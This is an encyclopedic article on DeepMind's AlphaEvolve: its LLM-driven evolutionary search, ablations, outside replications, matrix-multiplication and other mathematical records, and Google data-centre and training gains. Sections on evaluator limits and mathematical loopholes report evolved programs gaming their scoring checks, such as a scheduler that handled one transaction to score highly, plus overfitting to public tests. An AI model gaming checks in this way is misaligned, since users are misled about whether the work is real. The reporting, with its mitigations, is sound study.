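# AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms

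## What AlphaEvolve is and how its search works

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms. A user supplies a working computer program and an automatic test that scores it. Large language models (LLMs) from Google's Gemini family, which are trained on text and code and can generate both, then repeatedly rewrite parts of the program. The system keeps the better versions as material for further rewriting.

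Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025. The results in the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), include a way to multiply two 4×4 complex-valued matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, and savings in Google's data centres and in the training of Gemini. A white paper by eighteen researchers, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues' *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes the method.

AlphaEvolve uses evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of candidates, alters the promising ones and retains variants that score well or add variety. Researchers have evolved computer programs this way for decades, but they had to write by hand the rules for altering the code, and good rules are hard to design. AlphaEvolve replaces those rules with an LLM, whose changes tend to resemble the ones a programmer would try.

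### Descent from FunSearch

DeepMind had already combined LLMs with evolution in FunSearch, a 2023 system that evolved a single short Python function. Novikov and colleagues compare FunSearch with AlphaEvolve as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code evolved | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a program | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
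| LLM samples used | millions | thousands |
| Scores optimised | one | several at once |
| Effect of larger LLMs | no benefit | better results |

These differences depend on one another. A stronger LLM wastes fewer attempts, so the search needs fewer samples and can test each one for longer. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible. Their comparison describes the systems' typical behaviour and is not based on running both on the same problems.

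### One turn of the loop

The white paper illustrates the loop with an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into ten classes. The user starts with a file of ordinary code and puts special comments around the only blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. In this example, those blocks define the network and its training settings. The starting code has to run, but it can be as simple as functions that return a constant.

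The user also writes the evaluator, the code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. For the classifier, the scores are accuracy, a score based on log loss (which penalises confident mistakes) and the average of the two. Higher scores are always better, so if the user wants a fast program, the evaluator has to return the running time with a minus sign.

At the start of each turn, the system draws programs from the program database, which stores past programs and their scores. It picks one program to improve and a few others as inspiration. In the example, the program to improve contains three residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) and has an accuracy of 0.862 and an average score of 0.624. The inspiration is an earlier, plainer network with an accuracy of 0.796 and an average score of 0.513.

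A component called the prompt sampler then assembles the LLM's prompt. The prompt contains both programs with their scores, instructions on how to write an edit, and any background the user has added, such as equations or a research paper. The sampler can vary the wording at random. It can also include advice that an LLM wrote in an earlier step. AlphaEvolve evolves this advice in a separate database, a technique the developers call meta-prompt evolution.

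The LLM responds with search-and-replace edits, each of which quotes an exact passage of the current program and gives its replacement. One edit to the classifier increases the number of residual blocks from three to six, on the grounds that a larger network can learn more complex features. Another replaces Adam, the routine that adjusts the network's weights during training, with AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights to limit overfitting. If the code is very short, the user can have the LLM rewrite the whole block instead.

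AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the new program through the evaluator, and stores it in the database with its scores and output. The LLM's reasons for the edit don't affect the scores. If a larger network did worse on these pictures, the score would fall and the edited program would be less likely to appear in later prompts. Many such turns run at the same time because the developers built the system to test as many ideas as possible within a budget, not to finish any single turn quickly.

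For mathematical problems, the program that AlphaEvolve evolves is often a search procedure and not the answer itself. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied the system to 67 problems. Their team included the mathematician Terence Tao and one of AlphaEvolve's developers. A call to an LLM is slow and expensive, while checking one candidate graph or packing of circles may take almost no time, so a conventional search can do better by testing far more candidates. The team therefore had AlphaEvolve evolve heuristics, quick rules that usually give good answers without guaranteeing the best. Each heuristic had a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score was that of the best object it produced. One LLM call could then lead to a search through millions of candidates. The winning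 heuristics tended to make large, rough gains early in a run and fine adjustments later.

### Two models, staged tests and a varied pool

In 2025 AlphaEvolve used two LLMs. The faster one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced most of the suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. Georgiev and colleagues later compared a strong LLM with one that cost roughly 15 times less per unit of input and 30 times less per unit of output. On a fairly easy inequality problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but was still the most economical choice, beating the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder finite geometry problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed strong and weak ones, perhaps because a weaker model adds variety.

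Google has since moved to newer models. In the version for cloud customers, experiments created since 26 October 2026 use Gemini 4 Argon by default, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. Using a mixture of models is now optional, and customers can name up to two and set the share of calls that goes to each.

Testing is often the slowest part, so the evaluator can work in stages. It first runs each new program on small, easy tests, and only programs that do well go on to harder ones. This way, it can reject a faulty program in seconds instead of hours. The user can also have a separate LLM grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as how simple a program is.

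A user can also have AlphaEvolve optimize several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often helped even when only one score mattered. They tentatively suggest that programs that excel on different measures tend to be built differently, so including them in prompts leads the LLM to make more varied proposals.

Variety matters because a search that only ever alters its current best program can get stuck. A mediocre program may contain the idea that a later, much better one needs. AlphaEvolve's database draws on two older techniques for this, MAP-Elites and island models, but the white paper does little more than name them. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, describe both in detail for an open-source system of the same type:

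- MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by features other than the score and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to encryption code, gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. A short program then competes only with other short programs, and a longer one with a higher score cannot push it out.
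- Islands are separate pools that evolve on their own. From time to time the system copies good programs from one island to its neighbours. In CodeEvolve the very best program of an island never migrates, so that one early success does not take over every pool.

### The evaluator and its limits

AlphaEvolve works only where a program can score the results. Novikov and colleagues call this its main limitation, since much of natural science depends on experiments that nobody can yet simulate or automate. The evaluator also has to reward partial progress. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs, because it gave credit for near misses.

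Selection depends only on the score, so the search can exploit any gap between the score and the user's real aim. For example, an evaluator that tested the image classifier on its training pictures would favour a network that had memorised them. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in mathematical evaluators.

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, for example, Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) ran three open-source evolutionary systems on the standard task of putting 100 database transactions in an order that finishes quickly. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all 100 appeared. One evolved program scheduled only one transaction and scored about four times as high as any earlier result. Such an exploit also spreads, because the search builds new programs from high-scoring ones. The team's companion paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search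 Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), describes a run in which the top 69 distinct programs all relied on this exploit.

A program can also do the task as intended and still overfit the test. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) rescored programs that four open-source systems had evolved for programming contests, this time on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system's public score rose while its hidden rating fell by 1,610 points.

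### The developers' ablations

An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much worse the system does without it. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two tasks. One was finding faster ways to multiply matrices, which amounts to splitting a three-dimensional array of numbers into as few simple pieces as possible. The other was the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping.

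| Part removed | What ran instead | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | every prompt contained the same initial program | both |
| Context | prompts had no background on the problem | both |
| Meta-prompts | the LLM wrote no advice for later prompts | matrices |
| Whole-file evolution | only the loss function, which measures a candidate's error, could change | matrices |
| Mixture of large and small LLMs | one small LLM | matrices |

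Every reduced version did worse than the full system, and the developers conclude that each part contributes significantly. They ran these tests themselves, on two problems where AlphaEvolve had already set records. They averaged the results over three runs per setting and reported them only as curves on a combined scale, so a reader cannot tell how much each part changed the number of multiplications or spheres.

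Three runs is also few for such a noisy process. Oved and colleagues ran each of their three systems forty times per task and found that the ranking changed with the number of runs. On a data-transfer task, one system ranked last based on a single run but first based on the best of forty.

Another weakness of the test without evolution is that it made two changes at once. The LLM no longer received earlier attempts, and the system no longer selected among them, so either change could explain the drop in performance.

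### Independent tests

DeepMind has not published AlphaEvolve's code, so outside researchers have mostly studied open-source systems modelled on it, such as OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. CodeEvolve, by Assumpção and colleagues, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problem instances from the white paper, but fell clearly short on inequalities about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. Given the same budget and LLMs as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, it found the best solution on six of the nine. It also beat AlphaEvolve's results on both instances of packing circles into a square when using a small open-weight model. The basic method therefore does not depend on anything private to Google. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is loose, though, because CodeEvolve had a published score to aim at and in some runs used Gemini 2.5, a newer generation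 of models.

Pelleriti and colleagues studied what such systems do during a run by recording 121 runs of 100 steps each, across four open-source systems and 16 tasks. In the median run, about 30% of the lines of code that the LLM added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The most common kind of edit changed numerical settings. Structural changes to the algorithm were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

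The team then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings with a conventional automatic tuner, using only 24 evaluations per program. For 13 of the 15 programs, the tuned version matched or beat the best program of the whole run. A conventional tuner could therefore have replaced much of the later search on these problems, with less computation. However, the tuner started from program structures that evolution had already found, and AlphaEvolve's own runs are much longer than these, with thousands of samples.

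Other researchers have asked whether evolution is needed, or whether one could sample many programs from an LLM and keep the best. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, spent $20 per method on each of nine problems from the white paper, using ShinkaEvolve in place of AlphaEvolve. Their simplest method, which sampled programs independently, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A second method showed the LLM earlier programs that had run without error, chosen at random regardless of score. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve's reported results on four. Gideoni et al. could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain.

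Changes outside the search had larger effects. For an inequality from Fourier analysis, where a smaller bound is better, every method, including AlphaEvolve, lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem by hand, all the methods they ran reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in three of three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

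It is hard to set a fair budget for comparing evolution with independent sampling, because an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs and so uses more tokens, the units of text that LLMs process, than a fresh request. Oved and colleagues measured the difference over 600 runs on five tasks and found that one evolutionary step used about six times as many tokens as one independent sample. When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 pairings of system and task, and in one of those 12 it was no better than sampling. In the other three, it led by 23 to 28%. All three involved the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible, and where repeatedly editing a good program keeps improving the result.

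The paper says evolution's usual margin is often "an accounting artifact", but its figures support a milder reading. With the programs that cheated at transaction scheduling removed, switching from equal steps to equal tokens lowered the average lead only from 9% to 7%. Evolution was also still improving when the comparison had to stop, while sampling had nearly levelled off, so a longer comparison would probably have widened the gap. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of control programs for mobile networks, found the same pattern over 64 proposals per run, with evolution continuing to improve and plain prompting gaining little after the first few draws. That study counted proposals rather than tokens, which favours evolution.

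A lead of a few per cent can also determine whether a result beats the existing record. In the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, AlphaEvolve raised the record for the sum of the radii from 2.634 to 2.6358, an increase of less than a tenth of one per cent. In the $20 tests by Gideoni and colleagues, independent sampling reached 2.632, just short of the old record, while the method that showed the LLM earlier programs reached 2.6359.

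These studies support feeding earlier programs back to the LLM, at least on problems that reward many small improvements. They give much weaker support for elaborate rules about which programs to feed back. However, none of the equal-budget tests ran AlphaEvolve itself, and one result suggests that the simple methods are not full substitutes for it. For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. With $20, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and both simple methods reached 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a far larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, but without details of either, nobody outside DeepMind can tell how much of the gap is due to its search.

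## Faster matrix multiplication and other open mathematical problems

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices A and B is to pair each row of A with each column of B, multiply the matching entries and add the results. The top left entry of the product, for example, is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the whole product takes eight. For n×n matrices, the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications.

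### Strassen's method

In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications. It starts with seven products:

- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries of the result. The top row is m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ and m₃ + m₅, and the bottom row is m₂ + m₄ and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆. In m₃ + m₅, for instance, the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms have opposite signs and cancel, which leaves a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

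This saves one multiplication but takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, which isn't worthwhile for single numbers but is when the entries are themselves matrices. Adding two m×m blocks takes m² operations, while multiplying them in the ordinary way takes about 2m³. For large blocks, the number of multiplications therefore determines most of the computing time, which is why researchers count them.

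Strassen's method multiplies two 4×4 matrices by treating each as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks. It uses seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49 instead of the standard method's 64. Each further doubling of the matrix size multiplies the count by seven. The number of multiplications for n×n matrices therefore grows as n to the power log₂7, or about 2.807, as Chan explains in *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2020).

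### Rank

Each of Strassen's seven products multiplies a weighted sum of A's entries by a weighted sum of B's entries. Any method of this kind with r multiplications has the form

AB = L₁(A)R₁(B)P₁ + … + Lᵣ(A)Rᵣ(B)Pᵣ

where each L(A) and R(B) is a weighted sum, and each P is a fixed matrix of weights that determines where the product goes in the result.

Mathematicians also describe the task as a three-dimensional array, or tensor. It has a 1 wherever an entry of A times an entry of B contributes to an entry of the result, and a 0 elsewhere. For 4×4 matrices, the array measures 16×16×16 and contains 64 ones. Each term in the formula corresponds to a simple array built from three lists of weights, and these simple arrays must add up to the full array. The rank is the smallest number of terms that can do this. Because every term keeps A's entries to the left of B's, the method also works on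 blocks.

Ranks are hard to find. The best known method for 3×3 matrices takes 23 multiplications, and when AlphaEvolve appeared nobody knew whether that was the minimum.

### What AlphaEvolve evolved

Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve evolve a program that searches for decompositions numerically, rather than write down the 48 multiplications directly. The initial program was a standard one that chose random weights, measured how far the sum of the terms was from the target array, and used gradients (the direction in which the error falls fastest) to adjust the weights.

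The white paper shows one evolved version of the program, which took 15 successive mutations to produce. AlphaEvolve made the random starting weights smaller to favour solutions with few terms. It added a penalty on large weights, a limit on their size that tightened and relaxed in cycles, and noise in the weights and gradients to make the search explore more. It also widened the range of training settings that the program tried.

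The evaluator ran each program on several matrix sizes from many random starts. It scored the program on the fewest terms found for each size and the share of starts that reached that number. Because errors in an approximate decomposition would carry over into every product, the evaluator rounded each weight to the nearest integer or half-integer to make sure the result was exact. The prompt included an instruction to find weights close to these values, and the evolved program gained an extra error term that pushed the weights towards them.

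AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 combinations of sizes. These are some of its results:

| Matrices multiplied | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 2×4 by 4×5 | 33 | 32 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

For some sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the initial program. The 4×4 result came from a simple initial program.

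### What one multiplication saves

The reduction compounds when the method is applied recursively to smaller and smaller blocks. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can be split into a 4×4 grid six times, because 4⁶ = 4,096. Strassen's method then uses 49⁶, or about 13.8 billion, multiplications, and the new one uses 48⁶, or about 12.2 billion, which is 11.6% fewer. The exponent for how the number of multiplications grows with matrix size falls from 2.807 to log₄48, or about 2.792.

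A practical program would stop splitting the matrices after a level or two and use the ordinary method for the remaining blocks, because additions take most of the running time once the blocks are small. One level of the new method saves 2% of the multiplications, and two levels save 4%.

The new method also needs more additions. A version from Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic's *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (2026) takes 355 additions and shifts (multiplications or divisions by powers of two), compared with 198 additions for Strassen's original formulas applied twice. On real chips, moving data in and out of memory can take longer than the arithmetic, and AI accelerators have circuits designed for ordinary matrix multiplication. Google's speed-up of a matrix multiplication kernel for Gemini training came from a better way of cutting matrices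 into tiles, not from this algorithm.

### Was it the first improvement in 56 years?

The white paper's abstract calls the result "the first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting". Thequalifier "in this setting" is important because mathematicians have long known how to multiply 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with fewer than 49 multiplications.

In 1968, a year before Strassen's paper, Shmuel Winograd published a method based on the identity

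a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The product a₁a₂ involves only A, so one can compute it once per row and reuse it for every column. Similarly, one can compute b₁b₂ once per column and reuse it for every row. For 4×4 matrices, this takes eight products within A, eight within B and 32 that mix the two, or 48 in total. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

However, the identity assumes that b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂, which is true of numbers but not of matrices in general, so neither method works on blocks or gives a bound on the rank. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but cannot be applied recursively. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor found a 47-term decomposition in 2022, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

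AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to improve on Strassen's 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, a record that had stood for more than half a century. Dumas and colleagues note that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar complex-valued result in a paper dated November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* nonetheless credits AlphaEvolve with the first decomposition of this kind.

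### Davis's doubts and the later versions

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubted that the result had much practical or theoretical value. He pointed out that the method uses complex numbers even when both matrices are real. One complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the method would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications. He also noted that theorists already had methods with an exponent of about 2.37, though these are completely impractical. Davis stressed that he was not an expert on the subject.

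Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic resolved the first objection within a few weeks, in June 2025, by publishing an equivalent method with rational weights, which works in any number system that allows division by two. They obtained it by a change of coordinates that turns one valid decomposition into another.

Their 2026 version limits rounding errors, which tend to build up in fast methods and are one reason to avoid these methods in practice. By one measure, its error bound grows as n^2.386, compared with n^2.772 for Strassen's method. Strassen's method has the better bound under the measure used in most earlier work, but the new version was almost always more accurate in tests on random matrices.

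Nobody appears to have reached 47 yet. In August 2026 Epoch AI listed the problem as unsolved and said that few people believe 48 is the minimum. The University of Lille's online catalogue, *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, still listed 48 as the best known rank in early November.

### The exponent ω

The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the smallest power of n, up to arbitrarily small margins, at which the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices can grow as n increases. Any decomposition for a fixed size, such as 4×4, gives an upper bound on ω, but often a weak one. The 48-term method gives a bound of about 2.792, whereas Don Coppersmith and Winograd had already brought the bound below 2.376 by 1990.

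Progress after that was slow. By 2025 the upper bound on ω was 2.371339, and the methods behind it had turned the search for a better bound into an optimisation problem. Any parameter values that satisfy certain constraints prove an upper bound, and better values prove a smaller one. This kind of problem suits AlphaEvolve because a program can score every attempt.

In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues' *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* lowered the upper bound on the exponent to 2.371177. The researchers first reformulated the problem so that accelerators could handle a larger version, with about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000. Their own gradient-based optimiser reduced the bound by about 0.000097. They then let AlphaEvolve rewrite the optimiser. Each candidate ran for about five hours on one graphics processor, starting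 from the best values its parent program had found. This brought the total reduction to 0.000162, about 40% of which came from AlphaEvolve. A separate program confirmed the bound in exact rational arithmetic.

Dupont and colleagues expected that any larger improvement would need new mathematical ideas, and a larger improvement came within weeks. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a bound of 2.258 in late September and a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. Faisal's *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (2026) attributes the proof to an unnamed internal model. The proof starts from polynomial multiplication and does not use the optimisation problem AlphaEvolve had worked on. Four days after the proof, Zadeh's *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured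 optimization* (2026) used a conventional optimiser to improve AlphaEvolve's figure within the older approach, reaching 2.37115924.

Other researchers soon found their own proofs of the 9/4 bound. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives one in Strassen's style. It constructs a fixed rule for multiplying block matrices and applies it recursively to get an exponent arbitrarily close to 9/4. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) extends the bound to methods that use only integer coefficients.

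On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that ω is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had hoped for 2, a goal that Quanta Magazine described in *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021). The proof assumes that some method beats 9/4. Applying that method repeatedly would shrink a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separately proved minimum, which is a contradiction. Maier explains that OpenAI also formalised the result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The formal version leaves out division, which makes little difference to the exponent.

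The theorem leaves the 4×4 problem open. The minimum it gives for n×n matrices is half of n^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, rounded up. For n = 4 that is only 12, so a method with 47 remains possible. The theorem also doesn't make AlphaEvolve's 48-term method obsolete, because a better exponent doesn't necessarily give a better method for small matrices.

### Fifty problems, then 67

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Some improvements were tiny. In a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets, AlphaEvolve lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Others were larger. In a hexagon-packing problem, it reduced the side of the outer hexagon from 4.000 to 3.942.

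The best-known result was the arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The proved upper limit is 868, so a large gap remains. Davis was unsure how much experts would care about the result. He thought an earlier study of geometric symmetries, which had produced a record in the same dimension, was more likely to lead to further progress. He also criticised DeepMind for describing only the problems on which AlphaEvolve had set records, and for not publishing how much human effort and computing each had taken.

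The later 67-problem study by Georgiev and colleagues partly addressed this criticism by including the problems on which AlphaEvolve failed. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most. The system could normally help with only one side of a question, because it finds examples but does not prove that no better example exists.

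In most of these experiments, AlphaEvolve searched for one good object of a given size. In some, the researchers asked for a program that would work at every size and scored it on many sizes. They used this approach on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a finite space whose coordinates are the remainders after division by a prime p. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a family of sets with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The earlier bound had the same first two terms but a less precise error term.

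Google's reasoning system Deep Think then proved the formula, and another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. The proof in four dimensions involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

Human advice helped AlphaEvolve considerably. For Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, it at first did not reach the best known size in two dimensions. After the researchers mentioned in the prompt that this size was possible, it quickly came close and later matched it. In higher dimensions it found a complicated construction that the researchers simplified by hand into a better one, which led to a separate paper by Tao. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions within reach of current mathematics, but is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new insight.

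### Loopholes in mathematical evaluators

The kind of cheating that occurs in software tests can also occur in mathematical problems, because an evaluator often has to approximate the definition that a construction must meet. For example, if a problem asks for a function that is never negative, a simple evaluator checks the function at a finite number of points, so a function that dips below zero between them can still get a high score. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited discrete approximations of this kind, and also evaluators that relied on unreliable answers from cheap LLMs.

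Adding more points only makes the gaps between the points smaller. It is more reliable to search only for objects that a finite test can check completely. For example, a step function has a single value on each step, so checking every step shows whether it is ever negative. The matrix multiplication experiments avoided a similar problem by rounding the weights, and Dupont and colleagues did so by repeating the final calculation in exact arithmetic.

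### Which records still stand

Several of AlphaEvolve's records from 2025 have been beaten, some of them by later that year, as Georgiev and colleagues noted. Gideoni and colleagues improved AlphaEvolve's bound for the Fourier analysis inequality, and CodeEvolve found better packings of circles in a square. The bound on ω, from August 2026, lasted less than two months. The 48-term method for 4×4 matrices has lasted longer, although the versions with rational weights are now more useful than the original.

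## Data-centre scheduling, chip design and Gemini training

Most of AlphaEvolve's engineering results concern Google's own data centres, chips and model training, so they are harder for outsiders to check than its mathematical records, whose constructions are public. The developers chose parts of these systems that run constantly, so that even a small improvement would add up.

### A scheduling rule for Borg

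Borg assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs a certain number of processors (CPUs) and a certain amount of memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half of its CPUs are idle, no other job can use those CPUs. Such leftover capacity is called stranded resources. Avoiding it is a form of bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few boxes as possible, but with two sizes for each item, CPU and memory. Borg also has to place each job without information about which jobs will arrive next.

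Borg therefore relies on a heuristic that scores every suitable machine. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to Borg's other objectives. Novikov and colleagues had an early version of AlphaEvolve start from the heuristic then in use, and it arrived at this rule:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free CPUs that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. For a job that needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory, the rule gives these scores:

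| Free CPUs | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 |
| 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4.0 |
| 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |

The sum of m/c and c/m is smallest when c and m are equal, meaning that the job uses up both resources at the same rate. The machine with 4 CPUs and 64 GB scores worst because two such jobs would take all its CPUs and leave 48 GB of memory unusable. The separate terms c and m give higher scores to machines with more free capacity, so the largest machine scores best, and the exact fit scores below the other two balanced machines even though it would leave nothing unused.

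Balance depends on the job as well as the machine. A job that needs 1 CPU and 16 GB would score −2.5 on the machine with 4 CPUs and 64 GB, but −5.5 on the one with 4 CPUs and 16 GB.

The team scored candidates in a simulator of Google's data centres, using historical snapshots of workloads and capacity. It then tested the best-scoring rule on recent data that AlphaEvolve had not seen. The rule beat the old one, so Google introduced it across its fleet. Later measurements agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. According to the launch announcement by Novikov and colleagues, the rule had been in use for more than a year by May 2025.

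Borg rules out machines that cannot run a job before the heuristic ranks the rest, so a bad heuristic could have wasted capacity but could not have sent a job to an unsuitable machine. Google preferred the evolved code to deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make these choices by trial and error. The code performed better, and engineers can understand, debug and predict a formula of a few lines much more easily than a network.

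This evidence is unusually strong for its field because it includes measurements in production. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, reviewed 14 systems in which LLMs plan how AI workloads use a computing cluster. They found that the evidence came largely from simulations and that only AlphaEvolve reported use in production. But Google measured its own system, and the white paper does not explain how the company estimated how many resources the old rule would have stranded after the switch. Outsiders can't rerun the comparison because they have the new formula but not the old one or the test data.

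Tests on Microsoft data suggest that gains of this kind are plausible. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) had an LLM agent write rules for packing virtual machines onto servers, and tested them on public records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their best approach needed about 8.5% fewer servers on average than tight packing, a rule from the Kubernetes scheduler that puts each job on the machine it would leave fullest. This figure isn't comparable with Google's 0.7%, because tight packing is a simple baseline, while Google was replacing a rule it already relied on. The rules also have different goals. Tight packing is meant to keep whole machines free, while the Borg rule favours machines with more room.

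The same study shows that an average gain can hide losses. In another task, the agent optimised rules for choosing which requests to admit to a batch on a graphics processor (GPU). Rules optimised for their average result beat first-come, first-served by about 30%, but did worse on 7.5% of the request streams. When Karimi and colleagues instead scored each rule on the worst 5% of its comparisons with this baseline, these losses almost disappeared, but the average gain fell to about 12%. Google has reported only an average for Borg, so some of its data centres may have gained nothing or lost capacity.

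### Tiling in Gemini's training

A kernel is a low-level program that carries out one heavily used operation on an accelerator chip. One kernel that Google uses to train Gemini multiplies matrices on TPUs (Tensor Processing Units), the company's own AI chips. The matrices are far too large for the small, fast memory next to the chip's multiplication circuits, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. It loads one tile from each matrix, multiplies the two and adds the result to a tile of the output.

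Tile size matters because moving data takes time. To multiply two n×n matrices with square tiles of side t, the chip has to load about 2n³/t numbers, so doubling t halves the traffic. However, larger tiles take up more of the fast memory, which neighbouring operations also need, and the multiplication circuits work best with certain shapes. The best tiles for one matrix shape may also be poor for another. Engineers can either run an automatic search for every new shape, which interrupts their research, or write a heuristic that picks tiles for any shape, which takes detailed knowledge of the chip and the compiler.

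AlphaEvolve evolved a heuristic of this kind. The team collected realistic matrix shapes from people who used the kernel and timed the candidates on real TPUs using half of those shapes. It kept the other half to test whether the result carried over to new shapes. The evolved heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' heuristic did, and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. The white paper does not give separate results for the two halves.

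These figures imply that the kernel took up roughly 4–5% of training time. If its running time fell by 23%, its share was 1/23, or 4.3%. If it instead did 23% more work per second, its running time fell by 18.7% and its share was 5.3%. This estimate is calculated from rounded numbers and does not come from Google. Even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened training by only about 5%. Alexander Novikov told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces that will have the most impact when sped up.

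Tiling can't change the mathematical answer, because it affects only how the chip groups the multiplications for each entry and the order in which it adds the results. A different order can alter the last digits, since chips round their results. The evolved code chose only tile sizes, so it could not gain speed by skipping part of the calculation.

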